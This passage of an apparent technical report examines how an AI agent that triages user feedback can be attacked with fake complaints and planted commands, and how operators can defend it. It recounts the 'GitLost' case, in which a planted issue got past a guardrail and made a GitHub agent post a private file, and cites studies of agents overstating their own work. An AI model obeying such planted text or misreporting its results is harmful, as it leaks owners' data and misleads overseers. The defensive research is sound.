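The assumptions fit a seller of fake reviews better than someone attacking a feedback agent. A seller wants to change a product's average rating, so the fakes must make up a large share of its reviews. False complaints about a big app might make up 1% of its reviews. At that share, the limit for 50 accounts would be about 83% higher if g stayed the same.

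A bigger problem is that the attacker may have only one target. Suppose 81 fake accounts and 81 real users review the photo app, and none of them reviews anything else. FRAUDAR gives the fake accounts and the app a combined score of 0.19. An honest user who is the only reviewer of an obscure app scores 0.28 together with that app, so FRAUDAR would rank that user as more suspicious than the fake accounts. The method needs accounts that share several targets.

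The limit also doesn't guarantee that the accounts FRAUDAR returns are fraudulent. Hooi and colleagues ran it on 1.47 billion follower links from Twitter in 2009, and it found 4,031 accounts that followed most of the same 4,313 others. People who didn't know which accounts FRAUDAR had picked then examined a random sample. They found that 57% of the sampled followers in the group looked fraudulent, had been suspended by Twitter or no longer existed, compared with 12% of randomly chosen accounts and 25% of accounts with similar numbers of followers. FRAUDAR had clearly found a suspicious group, but deleting the whole group might have removed many honest users.

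Hired reviewers tend to share targets because they work for many customers. *FairPlay* (2017) looked for them on Google Play by counting how many other apps each pair of an app's reviewers had both reviewed. It averaged these counts over all the pairs in a group, and searched for groups with a high average whose members had posted within a few days of each other. In the example, counting the photo app too, A, B and C average 5 shared apps per pair, while all five accounts together average 2.9. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) also split an app's reviewers into several groups with many apps in common, each of which might belong to a different paid worker.

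A store can run such a search across all its apps, but a developer can do so only if the reviewers' profiles are public.

### Campaigns confirmed by other evidence

Researchers can test these methods properly only if they know independently which accounts belonged to a campaign. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) covers 46 political campaigns. Twitter had identified 45 of them and published the tweets. The other was the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the 2012 election, where the account names came from agents' laptops.

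They linked two accounts if both posted the same message within one minute, or if both shared the same tweet within one minute of each other at least ten times. In the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, these two signals caught 74% of the accounts on average. For the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, they caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. Even that error rate can produce more false alarms than hits if campaigns are rare. Simply sharing other accounts' tweets was a much worse signal, because ordinary users often do it too.

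Schoch and colleagues attribute the results to the motives of the people who post for a campaign. They are paid, they don't much care about the cause, and nobody checks them closely, so they copy and paste. They also posted mostly during office hours and less on days off, when ordinary users were more active.

These error rates are more believable than most because the tests compared campaign accounts with similar ordinary users, who lived in the same country, posted about as often, and in one version used the same hashtags at the same time. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) points out that comparing campaign accounts with random users often makes a detector look too good. Twitter may have found its 45 campaigns partly by looking for the same signals, which would inflate the 74%. The South Korean case doesn't have this problem, but it is only one campaign.

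Many campaigns are still this crude. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language accounts whose posts X had classified as Japanese. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 734,173 of these accounts posted mostly text that several accounts repeated. X later suspended 96.8% of that group, compared with 22% of a sample of the other accounts.

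In one study of coordinated accounts, a search for exact copies would have missed nearly all posts of the most common message. It appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched it exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links, user names and spaces. Most of the reactions to the accounts' most popular posts also came from other coordinated accounts, so a feedback agent that ranks complaints by likes or replies could count a campaign's support for itself. The study can't show how many subtler campaigns were running at the same time, because the researchers searched only for repeated text.

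### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

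Fake comments on the 2017 net neutrality repeal came from both sides. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for the repeal, at about 49 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it. Investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million, also against the repeal. Removing only one side's fakes would have made the count even more misleading.

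The industry group had hired marketing companies that collect people's contact details. These companies reused names and addresses they already had and falsely said that the people had agreed to take part. One used data stolen from another company and posted online. Checking that each comment had a real name and address would therefore not have stopped them. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

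According to internal documents, the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The FCC did repeal the rules, but its chairman seems to have wanted that anyway, so the comments may not have made any difference.

Schneier on Security (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argued that investigators caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make the next one harder to spot. People elsewhere have since complained about comments submitted in their names. In *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, Bowling (2026) reports that the state's attorney general said in October 2026 that a "substantial share" of the comments on a data centre's air permit raised concerns. One resident had said that somebody submitted comments supporting the project under her name without asking her.

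### When the anger is real

A broken update can produce most of the same signs as a coordinated campaign. If the photo app stops uploading pictures one morning, hundreds of people may post nearly identical one-star reviews within hours. Their other activity should look different from that of hired reviewers, because they have little in common except the app. The delay that Martens and Maalej found in bought reviews is less useful, because an attacker can post on the day of the update.

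An organised protest is harder to judge because its members really are coordinating. In 2017 the US Department of the Interior received about 98,000 nearly identical comments in one campaign about national monuments, according to *DOCKET* (2026). Campaigns like this usually give supporters a text to send, so a program that looks for copies can't tell whether the comments came from 98,000 people or one.

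Schoch and colleagues tested a genuine campaign in which Germans encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its members copied each other no more than random users did. But they wrote personal messages, and a protest whose organisers hand out a text to paste would look much more like astroturfing. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, found some of the signs of disinformation campaigns among ordinary political accounts. They recommend treating coordination as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no classifier may flag too many people. Schoch and colleagues object that this comparison used members of Congress and the British Parliament, whose staff often run their accounts. The objection weakens the result as evidence about ordinary citizens, but a company's customers may include organised groups too.

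Video game reviews are the closest match to software feedback. Players sometimes "review bomb" a game by giving it many extremely low scores, often because they are angry at the studio. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, trained a program to recognise such reviews from their wording. It classified 88% of reviews correctly, but missed 27% of the review bombs and wrongly flagged 4% of the other reviews.

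However, nobody had established that the "bombs" were dishonest or even coordinated. The study picked 68 games that users had rated at least four points lower than critics on a ten-point scale, and counted any user score of 1 or below as review bombing. The program therefore learned to recognise furious reviews of games that critics liked. Many of the words typical of these reviews concerned money, refunds and broken promises, which customers have every right to complain about.

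Real grievances can easily fit the pattern, as two games show. *Cyberpunk 2077* came out in 2020 with severe technical problems and got terrible user scores, which improved after the studio fixed the game. *Overwatch 2* received a surge of reviews in Chinese, 97% of them negative, after a business agreement ended and players in China lost access to their accounts. The study left out the Chinese reviews because it used only English ones. A feedback agent that dismissed either surge as an attack would have ignored a real failure that affected many users.

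### Campaigns that reword and wait

A language model can remove the signals that exposed human copy-and-paste campaigns. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added invented campaigns to real data from 195 public Telegram channels. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels run by a language model, which hid their message among ten ordinary posts a day. The table shows how often a detector would rank a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%.

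| Signal | Score against a careless campaign | Score after the campaign adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% | 36% to 53% if each channel rewords the message |
| Posting at the same time | 95% to 97% | 42% to 54% if posts are up to six hours apart |
| The same link | 100% | No use if the campaign drops the link |
| Similar meaning | 100% with four campaign posts per channel a day | 87% to 94% with one vaguely worded post a day |

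Comparing meanings worked very well against busy campaigns, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The scores for quiet campaigns also look good, but on average at most one of the ten channels the detector found most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The others were real channels that happened to resemble each other.

When the detector caught 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, it also wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real ones. It wrongly flagged about 30% of the channels that mainly passed on news from elsewhere or promoted alternative views of world politics, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. In software feedback, the equivalent of the channels flagged most often might be a group of users who all repeat what they read on the same forum.

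A campaign to spread a false complaint is likely to resemble the quiet campaigns, since each account needs to post only once. The comparison isn't exact, because Telegram channels post constantly, unlike most reviewers, and real attackers might behave differently from the invented ones. Advocacy groups already use software that swaps in synonyms or reorders sentences, and *DOCKET*'s duplicate matching treats the reworded comments as unrelated.

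AI-run accounts may still be detectable from how they coordinate. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that such accounts can develop the same coordination patterns as real campaigns without anyone directing them. But detection may get harder as honest people use language models to write. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also hid campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a model wrote the ordinary posts too. Those posts were about 40 times more alike than real ones, and every detector failed. If thousands of customers let a chatbot write their bug reports, the reports might look like a campaign.

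Honest people can also repeat a campaign's message. In the simulation, ordinary channels that saw the false claims repeated them in their own words, and the detector flagged some of those channels. A user who reads an invented warning about login codes and passes it on in good faith would look just like one of the fake accounts.

### Discount, hold or investigate

An operator can give a suspicious group of reports less weight, as Jindal and Liu suggested for single reviews. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency responds to comments, counted each cluster of nearly identical comments once to check that form letters weren't driving its results. Counting this way works well against copied reports. If the 81 false complaints about login codes all had the same text, they would count as one, and their score would drop from 243 to 3.

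But the rule can help an attacker who rewords. Suppose 60 of the 120 people with the upload bug paste in the same error message. The rule counts them as one person, so the bug's score falls from 240 to 122, and the attacker needs only 41 differently worded reports to beat it instead of 81. Discounting should therefore depend on several signals, such as whether reports target the same obscure thing as well as whether they share text. An operator that wants to know how many people a bug affects should also count every real person, even if they all sent the same sentence.

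Holding a suspicious group of reports gives the operator time to investigate. Coronado-Blázquez mentions that review sites have tried a 48-hour wait after a game's release. A similar wait for a feedback agent would delay reports just when a broken release makes them most useful. It would be better to let an engineer see the complaint immediately and hold only the code change.

An investigator has to find out whether the senders exist and meant what they sent. In 2025 an air quality regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails against a plan to phase out gas appliances, all sent through an AI-powered advocacy service called CiviClick. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency examined the language and metadata and contacted about 175 senders. Five replied, and three of them said they hadn't written. CiviClick denies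 sending anything without consent.

Three out of five is worrying, but people whose names were misused may have been more likely to answer, and about 170 people didn't answer. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency told the Los Angeles Times it had too few replies to draw a firm conclusion. By then the board had rejected the plan, seven to five. A software company could expect more replies from customers who want their bug fixed, especially if it asks soon after they report it.

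A company can also run the blind check that Hooi and colleagues used. An employee would judge a mix of accounts from the suspicious group and randomly chosen accounts, without knowing which are which. If the employee finds about as many fakes in both sets, the suspicious group is probably just annoyed customers.

Asking everyone to prove who they are before they post would make campaigns harder to run, but it would also put off honest users. The planners interviewed by Planning Magazine worry that people won't comment if they fear a data leak, and suggest asking for something small, such as a postcode or an answer that shows the person has a stake in the matter. For a bug report, the app version and phone model would serve a similar purpose, though an attacker can look those up.

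## Which limits on the agent hold when its input is hostile?

An operator who can't reliably tell false reports from honest ones can still limit what a report can make the agent do. The defences depend on different assumptions. A warning in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. A detector works only if the attack is recognizable, and removing hidden text helps only if the attacker hid the command. Filtering by author assumes that trusted people write nothing harmful. Restricted tools and credentials limit the damage whatever the model outputs, as long as the operator has configured them correctly. Privilege separation assumes the least about the model, because it lets only a component that can't take actions read the reports.

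### Warnings and the wording of the task

The easiest defence to add is a rule in the agent's instructions. *Beyond the Payload*, an August 2026 study of commands planted in a repository's files, tested such rules along with other choices the operator makes. It covered 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 repositories and counted an attack as successful if the agent's computer sent out a secret. In a third of the runs, the agent had security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code.

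With these rules the agent warned its user more often, but the attacks' success rate didn't fall significantly. The warning often came too late to stop the planted script. A late warning helps even less when a feedback agent works overnight, since nobody may read it until morning.

The task mattered much more. These are the averages across all the rules and styles of request:

| What the operator asked for | Attacks that succeeded |
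|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Build a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The researchers also derived three prompt styles from 635 real prompts in screenshots on social media. Very short, indirect requests cut the odds of a successful attack by 29% compared with a plain request. The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this: the agent did less work and so never reached the script, or it explored more and noticed the planted files. Requests full of typos seemed slightly riskier, but that difference could be due to chance. An operator would therefore gain little from rewording the task, and can hardly stop the agent from running tests. The percentages don't transfer to user feedback, because the attacker in this study could edit any file in the repository.

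### Detectors and hidden text

A detector screens each report before it reaches the agent and blocks anything that looks like a command. Detectors that score well on fixed sets of attacks have repeatedly failed adaptive tests, in which the attacker keeps revising the text to get past the defence.

False alarms are the other problem. In the census of hidden text on GitHub, the stronger model raised about 31 for every real attack. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls content filtering a cat-and-mouse game. Attackers rephrase a command, split it across several fields or surround it with harmless text, and maintainers have to keep deciding how many false alarms to accept.

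Removing hidden text is simpler because it requires no judgement about what the text means. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a cleaning step that turns HTML tags into parentheses, strips control characters, blanks out links to sites the operator hasn't approved and cuts off very long posts. Removing the HTML comments stopped every attack in the replay, but cleaning doesn't remove commands written in visible text.

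### Filtering by author

GitHub can also decide what an agent sees by who wrote it. Its filter belongs to GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system behind its triage agent, which lets a team describe an automated job in plain English and hand it to an AI agent. The filter gives every issue, comment and pull request a level of trust:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that are already part of the main code |
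| Approved | Posts by the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Posts by past and first-time contributors |
| None | Posts by everyone else |

The operator chooses the lowest level the agent may read. Public repositories default to "approved", according to GitHub. That default blocks false complaints, hidden commands and harmful requests from strangers equally well, because the agent sees nothing that strangers write. If the photo-sharing app took its feedback from GitHub, the agent would miss both the 81 fake complaints about login codes and the 120 real ones about uploads.

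GitHub suggests the "unapproved" level for agents that sort community reports. That level would exclude most customers, because someone who has only reported bugs has no formal association with the project and is placed in the lowest level. To accept reports from the general public, the operator has to choose "none", which GitHub recommends only if people review the agent's output before applying it.

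A maintainer can let a single report through the filter by adding a label or, with an optional setting, a thumbs-up. This is probably the best way to use the filter in a feedback agent, though it requires a human to read reports, which the agent was supposed to do instead. The maintainer sees only the displayed page, so they could unknowingly approve hidden text along with the visible report unless the system has removed it. An issue's author can also edit it, and GitHub's documentation doesn't specify whether an edit cancels the approval, so an operator should find this out before relying on approvals.

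The filter can also treat a stranger's words as an employee's. This is a risk wherever a bot files users' requests, as in Kings_Herald. The filter treats everything in a private repository as approved, including a customer's complaint copied there by a web form. It does the same with anything from a bot on the operator's list of trusted accounts.

### How a public issue leaked private code

If a workflow does read strangers' posts, its security depends on what the agent can access. Sasi Levi of the security company Noma showed this on 6 July 2026 with a leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows that he named *GitLost*. Whenever an issue was assigned to someone, the vulnerable workflow started, and its agent read the issue's title and text and replied in a public comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

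Noma's issue looked like a follow-up from a head of sales after a customer meeting. It included a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. After an automated job assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly. The attacker needed only the ability to open an issue.

According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model had a guardrail and refused the request until Noma added a linking word that made it sound like part of the existing task. Noma attacked its own repositories, so the test shows that such a leak is possible, not that anyone has lost code this way.

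Each of the agent's permissions had a sensible purpose. Access to other repositories provides context, and public comments let a triage agent ask users for more details. Isbarov and colleagues describe the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out, which here was the public comment. A firewall that blocks unknown websites wouldn't have stopped the leak, since the agent never had to leave GitHub. A scan for leaked passwords would probably have missed it too, because the file was an ordinary project description.

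GitHub initially didn't answer questions from the press and hadn't added the warning that Noma proposed for its documentation, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. It later updated the documentation to describe the vulnerable setup but issued no security advisory, according to Callahan's *GitLost* (2026). Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* also mentions the update and says that Noma considers the design flaw unresolved.

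An operator can close the leak completely by giving the agent a key to the public repository only, because then no issue can make the agent open a private file. GitHub's recommended measures include limiting the key to one repository, according to Callahan. The Next Web wrote that the flaw has no code fix, which is fair as a description of the model, since a differently worded issue might manipulate it again, but misleading about the leak.

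GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026, as Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. By default the agent can only read. To post a comment or open a pull request, it writes a proposal, which a separate job with narrow permissions carries out after the agent has finished. Before that job runs, a second AI agent checks the proposal for leaked secrets and malicious code. This check is less dependable than the first agent's lack of write permissions, because the second agent is also a language model judging text that an attacker may have influenced.

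These protections don't cover workflows where the operator has granted direct write access or added custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). They also didn't originally cover leaks like Noma's. As of June, GitHub's filter labelled data from private repositories but didn't stop the agent from publishing it, though GitHub Next planned to add that restriction.

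### Comparing cheap defences

A fair test of a defence has to measure useful work as well as safety, because a defence that made the agent refuse every task would look perfectly safe. *RepoGuardBench* measured both for eight lightweight defences in 2,340 runs. Its agents had to repair code while the repository's files, issue texts, test logs or instruction files contained commands with harmless stand-ins for real attacks. Some defences changed what the model read, while others blocked certain actions.

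The two kinds of defence failed in different ways, and none of the five main defences clearly left the agent more useful than the others. The results for the strict sandbox, which limited what the agent could do, matter most to an operator. Only 2.1% of the attacks got through it, and most of those used an instruction file to make the agent delete tests. The sandbox restricted changes by file location, but a coding agent often has a good reason to edit test files, so location alone isn't enough to distinguish a repair from sabotage.

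All the agents in the main comparison ran on one family of small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder. The smallest model never attempted an unsafe action, probably because it was too weak to carry out the commands. The next three sizes attempted one in 22%, 58% and 83% of comparable runs. Current commercial models are much better at resisting such commands, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a new agent would behave. But a sandbox that checks only locations would have the same gap with any model.

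### Separating the reader from the actor

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) argued that agents can't do the same, because the user's input is meant to tell them what to do.

Privilege separation comes from operating systems, where a small trusted program does the sensitive work and the parts exposed to outsiders can make only certain requests of it. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed a version with two language models, in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text and a privileged model chooses the actions. The privileged model can pass along the quarantined model's output but can't read it. This is enough to summarise an email for a person, but not to fix a bug, because without reading the report the privileged model would have to guess what was wrong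 among perhaps thousands of files.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, opened a narrow passage between the two. The quarantined side may send whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. It may not send free text. A number can't contain a command, and neither can a choice from a list of harmless phrases. The researchers call the set of values that crosses a handoff. For their bug-fixing agent, it contains these fields:

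| Field | Permitted values | Possible entry for the upload bug |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bug | One of 52 listed types | Flawed or missing error handling |
| Size of the fix | Small, several places, or complex | Small |
| File | Its number in a list of the repository's files | 412 |
| First and last line | Two whole numbers | 210 and 245 |
| Role of these lines | One of eight listed roles | Suspected to contain the bug |

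The last three rows can repeat, so one handoff can point to several pieces of code. The agent then works as follows:

1. The quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores its own copy of the code and fills in the handoff.
2. The system replaces each file number with the file's name, using a list that it made before the run.
3. A planner, which hasn't seen the report, studies a clean copy of the code and writes three possible plans for a fix.
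4. A quarantined judge reads the report and the plans, compares the plans in pairs, and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The privileged agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan and writes the fix in another clean copy.

The planner has read nothing from the attacker, so its output doesn't need to be restricted. The judge can be allowed to read the report because it can return only a number.

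Jacob and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 180 real bugs from open-source projects. To measure security, they added a command to each report that told the agent to create an unrelated file. They also built two simpler agents with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Attacks that worked, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
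| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |

The 0% holds however clever the attacker's wording is, because no wording can get through. With this protection, the bug-fixing agent fixed 81 of the 180 bugs instead of 123, about a third fewer. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of the description, which often explains what the software should have done. They consider 45.0% still useful and point out that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, scored 48.0% on the full benchmark without any defence. If the two sets of bugs are about equally hard, the protection set the agent back by less than a year of progress in models.

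The guarantee covers only the fix that the privileged agent writes, and the test checked only whether that fix contained the unwanted file. The quarantined agent can still run commands in its own copy of the code, and if hijacked, it could try to send that code to the attacker. The operator therefore also has to keep passwords and network access away from the quarantined agent. The privileged agent trusts the repository, so a command already planted in the code would still reach it.

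The design suits bug reports much better than feature requests, which Jacob and colleagues removed from their test set. "Missing feature or functionality" is one of the 52 types, but no field can describe the feature. This helps protect a feedback agent, because the Kings_Herald player couldn't have told the privileged agent to award a million points, and Peng and colleagues' helpful-sounding advice to log more details couldn't have reached it. An attacker could at most influence where the agent looks and which of three plans it follows. But users' honest ideas couldn't reach the agent either, so somebody would have to write the specification for each new feature.

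### Reading each report alone

The shopping agent used a variation that would suit the earlier stages of a feedback agent. A product page has many reviews, and a single malicious one could hijack a model that reads them all together. In the protected version, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent that chooses what to buy gets only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

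A feedback agent could read complaints one at a time and record the affected part of the app, the version and the severity for each. If the agent starts each reading with no memory of the other reports, a command in one report to mark all the others as trivial could change only that report's entry. An ordinary program could then group and count the entries.

The median also makes it harder for an attacker to lower the severity of a real bug. Suppose all 120 genuine reports about failed uploads get a severity of 2. In the earlier example, 21 accounts claiming that a second try always works might persuade an agent to lower the whole group to 1. If each report is rated separately and a program takes the median, the attacker needs 121 accounts. The median doesn't protect against the invented complaint about login codes, because the attacker writes every report in that group and so controls the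 median.

Fixed fields also work poorly for anything new. A fault that fits none of the listed parts of the app would end up under "other", and a person would have to look at it. The user's original text can be attached to the ticket in Willison's sealed container, so that only employees, and not the coding agent, can read it.

### The defences against each route of attack

Combining the results above with earlier ones gives the following picture:

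| Defence | False evidence | Embedded instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Can help if it tells the model to doubt claims from a few similar accounts | Produces more alarms, but may not stop the attack | Helped only a little in Peng and colleagues' test |
| Detector of injected text | No effect | Catches familiar attacks, not adapted ones | Little effect, since the text looks normal |
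| Removal of hidden text | No effect | Stops hidden commands, not visible ones | Removes only the parts that the attacker hid |
| Filtering by author | Blocks strangers' reports, true or false | Blocks strangers' commands | Blocks strangers' requests, good or bad |
| Restricted tools and credentials | The agent can still act on a false report within its permissions | Limits the damage | Protects code that the agent can't change |
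| Type-directed privilege separation | No effect if the fields are valid | Keeps commands in the report away from the agent that acts | Blocks detailed requests, but can still point the agent at sensitive code |
| Reading each report alone | Stops one report from distorting others, but not a large campaign | Confines a command to its own report's entry | No effect on how the request is judged |

### A false report with valid fields

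Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their definition of prompt injection and list deception among the limits of their method. In the photo app, for example, somebody falsely reports that the login codes permanently lock people out. The report contains no command. The quarantined agent treats the report as true, finds the code that checks the login codes, and fills in the handoff. It gives the type as "incorrect conditional logic", describes the fix as small, and lists lines 88 to 120 of the login file as "suspected to contain the bug".

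Every value in the handoff is allowed, so it reaches the planner unchanged. The planner in effect receives a report that a working security check is faulty, and writes three plans to repair it. It has less reason for doubt than an ordinary agent would, because it can't see that the complaint was vague or came from a stranger. None of the 52 types means "no bug found". An operator could add one, but the quarantined agent would decide whether to choose it based on the same false report.

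The attacker still can't dictate the new code, and the planner may detect that the check works as intended. To determine this reliably, a component that hasn't relied on the report would have to test whether the codes lock anyone out.

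## Do checks made before acting stop false complaints?

The simplest way to check a bug report is to follow its steps and watch what happens. Coding agents often change the code without doing this. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 tasks based on reports of problems that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five models, running in four agent programs, still proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

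These reports had once been true, but like false ones, they described bugs that the current code didn't have. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but it also led them to leave the rest of a problem unfixed when an earlier fix had solved only part of it.

### What a demonstration proves

*WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can demonstrate a bug. It asked them for an executable witness, which is a specific input and a small program that feeds it to the right code and produces a visible failure, such as a crash. The researchers had Claude Code insert bugs into six Java projects, in places that an existing test covered, and kept only the bugs that the test exposed. This produced 1,300 cases of ten types, such as a reversed condition.

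They then removed the test and asked other agents to write their own. Each agent got the code, a description of the type of bug, its location and up to three attempts. These are the averages for 900 of the cases:

| Agent and model | Bugs demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 68.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.4% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% |
| OpenCode, GLM-4.7 | 45.9% |
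| OpenHands, Devstral 2 | 32.0% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | 18.2% |

Bugs were harder to demonstrate when more of the program had to run first. With reversed conditions, Codex's success rate fell from 80% when the original test ran through at most 40 functions to 52% when it ran through more than 120. Newer models probably do better, but these agents knew where in the code the fault was, which users rarely specify in a complaint.

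A witness proves that the software does a certain thing with a certain input, but not that this behaviour is a fault. For example, an agent might test a false complaint that login codes permanently lock people out of their photos. It might type five wrong codes, find that the app refuses a sixth for 15 minutes, and record the bug as reproduced. But this lock is temporary, and the company put it there to stop people guessing codes. To avoid this mistake, the agent needs a description of the correct behaviour that doesn't come from the complaint.

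In *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, the agent that checks each finding may not confirm it based on a working demonstration alone. The finding must also pass a separate check of reachability and behaviour.

An agent may also wrongly claim to have reproduced a problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the inaccurate claims that agents made about their own work overstated how well a task had gone. In one case, an agent announced "All clean" when the saved output showed only that a check had run. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which one agent writes a demonstration of the bug and another reruns it and decides whether the result proves the bug.

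### When the agent can't reproduce the bug

Many genuine complaints fail this test. *Bridging User Feedback and System Diagnosis* started with 616 app reviews about slowness, freezing or heavy use of memory and battery. Developers had replied to each one or mentioned it on GitHub, so most of the problems were probably real. The researchers reproduced only 55 by hand, about 9%. Some reviews were about old versions that were no longer available, and others described problems that depended on the user's own data or on a remote server. The paper's automated system then reproduced 40 of the 55, in about two and a half minutes each.

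A company testing its own app would have the old versions and the servers, so it should do better than 9%. Detailed reports also help. Xiao, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Bug Reproduction for Android Apps via Pre-Assessment of Visual Effects*, used 75 bug reports from 45 Android apps. Their system tries the relevant buttons on each screen and checks the effects before choosing the next step, and it reproduced 87.5% of the bugs.

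All of these tests used real bugs, so they don't show how often an agent would "reproduce" an invented one. But even if that never happened, a failed attempt would be weak evidence that a complaint is false. Let g be the share of complaints that are genuine and r the share of genuine ones that the agent can reproduce:

**Chance that an unreproduced complaint is genuine = g × (1 − r) ÷ (g × (1 − r) + 1 − g)**

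Suppose 90% of complaints are genuine. If the agent can reproduce 69% of those, as Codex did in the Java test, a complaint it fails to reproduce still has a 74% chance of being genuine. If it can reproduce only 9%, the chance is 89%, so the company learns almost nothing from the failure. The agent would have to reproduce more than 89% of genuine bugs for a complaint it couldn't reproduce to be more likely false than genuine.

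An operator therefore needs at least three labels: reproduced, not reproduced and contradicted. "Contradicted" should require positive evidence against the claim, such as code that makes the described fault impossible. Similarly, the checking agent in *PROBE* has to cite specific code when it rejects a finding, and may not reject one merely because it couldn't build a demonstration. A complaint labelled "not reproduced" could wait for more details from the user, with no code change in the meantime.

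### Checking the company's own records

A company can sometimes check a complaint against its own records. If login codes were locking people out of the photo app, the login server should have recorded it. How reliable such records are depends on who can create them. Anyone can send a made-up crash to a website's error collector, as the false Sentry reports showed. The login server adds an entry only when somebody tries to get into an account, so outsiders can't write whatever entries they want.

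Attackers can still stage the events they complain about. An attacker with 81 accounts can enter wrong codes on all of them and leave 81 authentic records of lockouts. The company should therefore check accounts the attacker is unlikely to control, such as those of customers who have paid for at least a year. If 50,000 of these customers logged in last month, lockouts among them were no more common than usual, and every lockout ended after 15 minutes, the complaint is almost certainly false.

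For other complaints, an empty record proves much less. An upload that fails on the phone may never reach the server, so the server could have no trace of the bug that 120 people reported. Users who have turned off data collection will also be missing from the record. Many faults don't produce an error. One reviewer in *Bridging User Feedback and System Diagnosis* complained that the text editor Markor struggled with files over 1 MB. The researchers opened a 3 MB file, and the phone's log showed a delay of more than three seconds. That supports the complaint, but somebody still has to decide whether three seconds is too long.

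### When two sources are really one

Brex's two-source rule seems to count channels rather than people, since Brex says "a single mention in one channel isn't enough". But one person can post on two websites, so the two sources aren't necessarily independent.

The rule can fail even when everyone is honest. A customer complains about a tooltip on a call, and the transcript goes into one tool. The account manager mentions the call in Slack, and a colleague files a ticket. The complaint now appears in three of the tools that Brex's agents search, but only one customer has made it.

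Two reports are independent if different people made them, nobody directed both, and neither person got the claim from the other. If one report in ten is false, two independent reports would both be false 1% of the time, while two reports by the same person might both be false 10% of the time. If, unknown to the operator, a fifth of all pairs each come from a single person, both reports in a pair would be false 2.8% of the time, nearly three times what the operator expects.

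| Pair of sources | Independent? |
|---|---|
| A Reddit post and an app review | Unknown, since one person can write both |
| A customer call and a Slack message about it | No |
| Two employees of the same customer | Doubtful, since their employer may have asked both to complain |
| Two customers at unconnected companies, each reporting before the claim was public | Probably |
| A complaint and the company's own test of the software | Yes, if the test doesn't take the complaint's word for what counts as a fault |

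To apply the rule properly, an operator would have to trace each mention back to the person who first made the claim, then check whether those people share an employer, a payment card or a device. This is possible for paying customers but usually not for strangers on public websites, so a test of the software is a better second source than another post.

### Approving the report or reviewing the code

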